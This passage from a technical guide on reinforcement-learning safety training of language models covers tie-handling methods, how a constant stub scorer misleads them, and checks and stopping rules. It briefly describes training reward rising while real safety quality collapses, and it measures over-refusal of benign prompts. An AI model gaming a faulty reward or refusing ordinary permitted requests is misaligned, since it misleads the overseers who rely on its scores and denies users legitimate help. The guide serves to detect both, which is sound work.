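The constant $\alpha$, usually 0.1, keeps the updates small. In a correct answer, the tokens where the policy was most uncertain get the largest reward, because Le and colleagues expect the important reasoning choices to occur there. In a wrong answer, these uncertain tokens get the smallest penalty, so the policy can still explore. Average accuracy on the six tests rose from 31.1% with GRPO to 33.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 49.9% to 55.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

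The entropy weighting seems essential. When Le and colleagues replaced it with a flat +1 or −1, the smaller model averaged 46.9% on three of the tests, about the same as GRPO's 46.8%, while the full method reached 49.9%. This is hard to reconcile with AVSPO, which reports large gains from giving every response in a tied group the same advantage. The result also depends on $\alpha$, since values of 0.05 and 0.30 gave no improvement over GRPO.

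Both methods were developed for mathematics with a checker that marks answers right or wrong. Safety scores are usually graded or ambiguous, and Le and colleagues name that kind of feedback as an open problem.

### Why these remedies do not repair a constant scorer

All of these methods are designed for ties that come from a working checker. With a stub that returns a constant reward, every group still ties, so filtering, resampling and more varied responses do not help. Graded scores help only because the developer has to replace the stub to get them.

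AVSPO and RL-ZVP are worse choices because they do change the policy. He and colleagues prove that when all the responses to a prompt $x$ are correct, AVSPO's average update points in the direction

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

where $A$ is the shared positive advantage and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the policy writes a response the checker accepts. With an accurate checker, following this direction makes correct answers more likely. A stub that returns 1.0 accepts everything, so $p_\theta(x)$ is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and the average update vanishes. What remains is the random drift of REINFORCE with a constant reward.

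The actual loss divides each response's contribution by its length, which the proof leaves out. With a constant positive advantage, the average update is therefore proportional to $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$, where $|y|$ is the response length. This trains the policy to write shorter responses, whether or not they are safe.

When every response gets the same positive reward, RL-ZVP treats them all as correct. Suppose the policy is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry". The entropy at that position is about 0.69, so the sampled word gets an advantage of +0.069. A later token with a 99% probability has an entropy of about 0.06 if one alternative has the rest, and gets only +0.006. The largest updates therefore come where the response turns toward compliance or refusal, and random sampling determines their direction. A stub reward of 1.0 also gives nearly every token a positive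 advantage, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of variety in a policy's responses mainly to such tokens.

A developer should therefore confirm that the scorer still works before turning on any remedy for ties.

### Routine checks and stopping rules

The quickest check is to rescore the safe and unsafe pairs from the start-up test about every 50 steps, using the same function and server as the training run. Twenty pairs need only 40 calls. If the safe responses no longer score clearly higher than the unsafe ones, the scorer has failed, even if the charts look good.

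Every 50 to 100 steps, the developer should also have the policy answer two fixed sets of prompts, one adversarial and one benign, that aren't in the training data. A held-out judge grades the answers to the adversarial set, and the developer should plot the average grade on the same chart as the training reward. The benign set measures over-refusal. With 500 benign prompts and a refusal rate of around 5%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a three-point rise in the refusal rate is probably real.

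Pappas recommends stopping training when the reward on evaluation prompts stops improving. This detects a policy that has memorized its training prompts, but not a faulty scorer, because the same function scores the responses to both sets of prompts. In run 1, the evaluation reward kept rising throughout what he considers a collapse.

Somebody also has to read responses. A random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one example of a habit that affects 10% of responses, but only an 18% chance for a habit that affects 1%. Adding some responses from groups where every response got the top score, and some on which the scorer and the held-out judge disagree, makes the reading more efficient. The share of responses that hit the length limit also helps show when to read more. Hugging Face's *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025), a log of training experiments,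 calls this share very handy for noticing when a run is going wrong.

It helps to write down the stopping rules before the run, because promising results partway through can make it tempting to continue. The numbers in this table are reasonable starting points, but no study has tested them.

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| The known safe and unsafe pairs no longer score differently | Stop at once, repair the scorer and resume from a checkpoint saved before the last successful check |
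| The safety score has zero standard deviation in three batches in a row | Pause and score the known pairs |
| More than half the groups tie, but the held-out judge and benign refusals look good | Add harder prompts, or finish the run |
| The training reward rises while the held-out judge's score falls in two evaluations in a row | Stop and return to the checkpoint that the held-out judge rated highest |
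| Refusals of benign prompts rise three points above their starting level | Stop and correct the helpfulness reward or the mix of prompts |
| The held-out judge's score has not improved in five evaluations | Finish the run |
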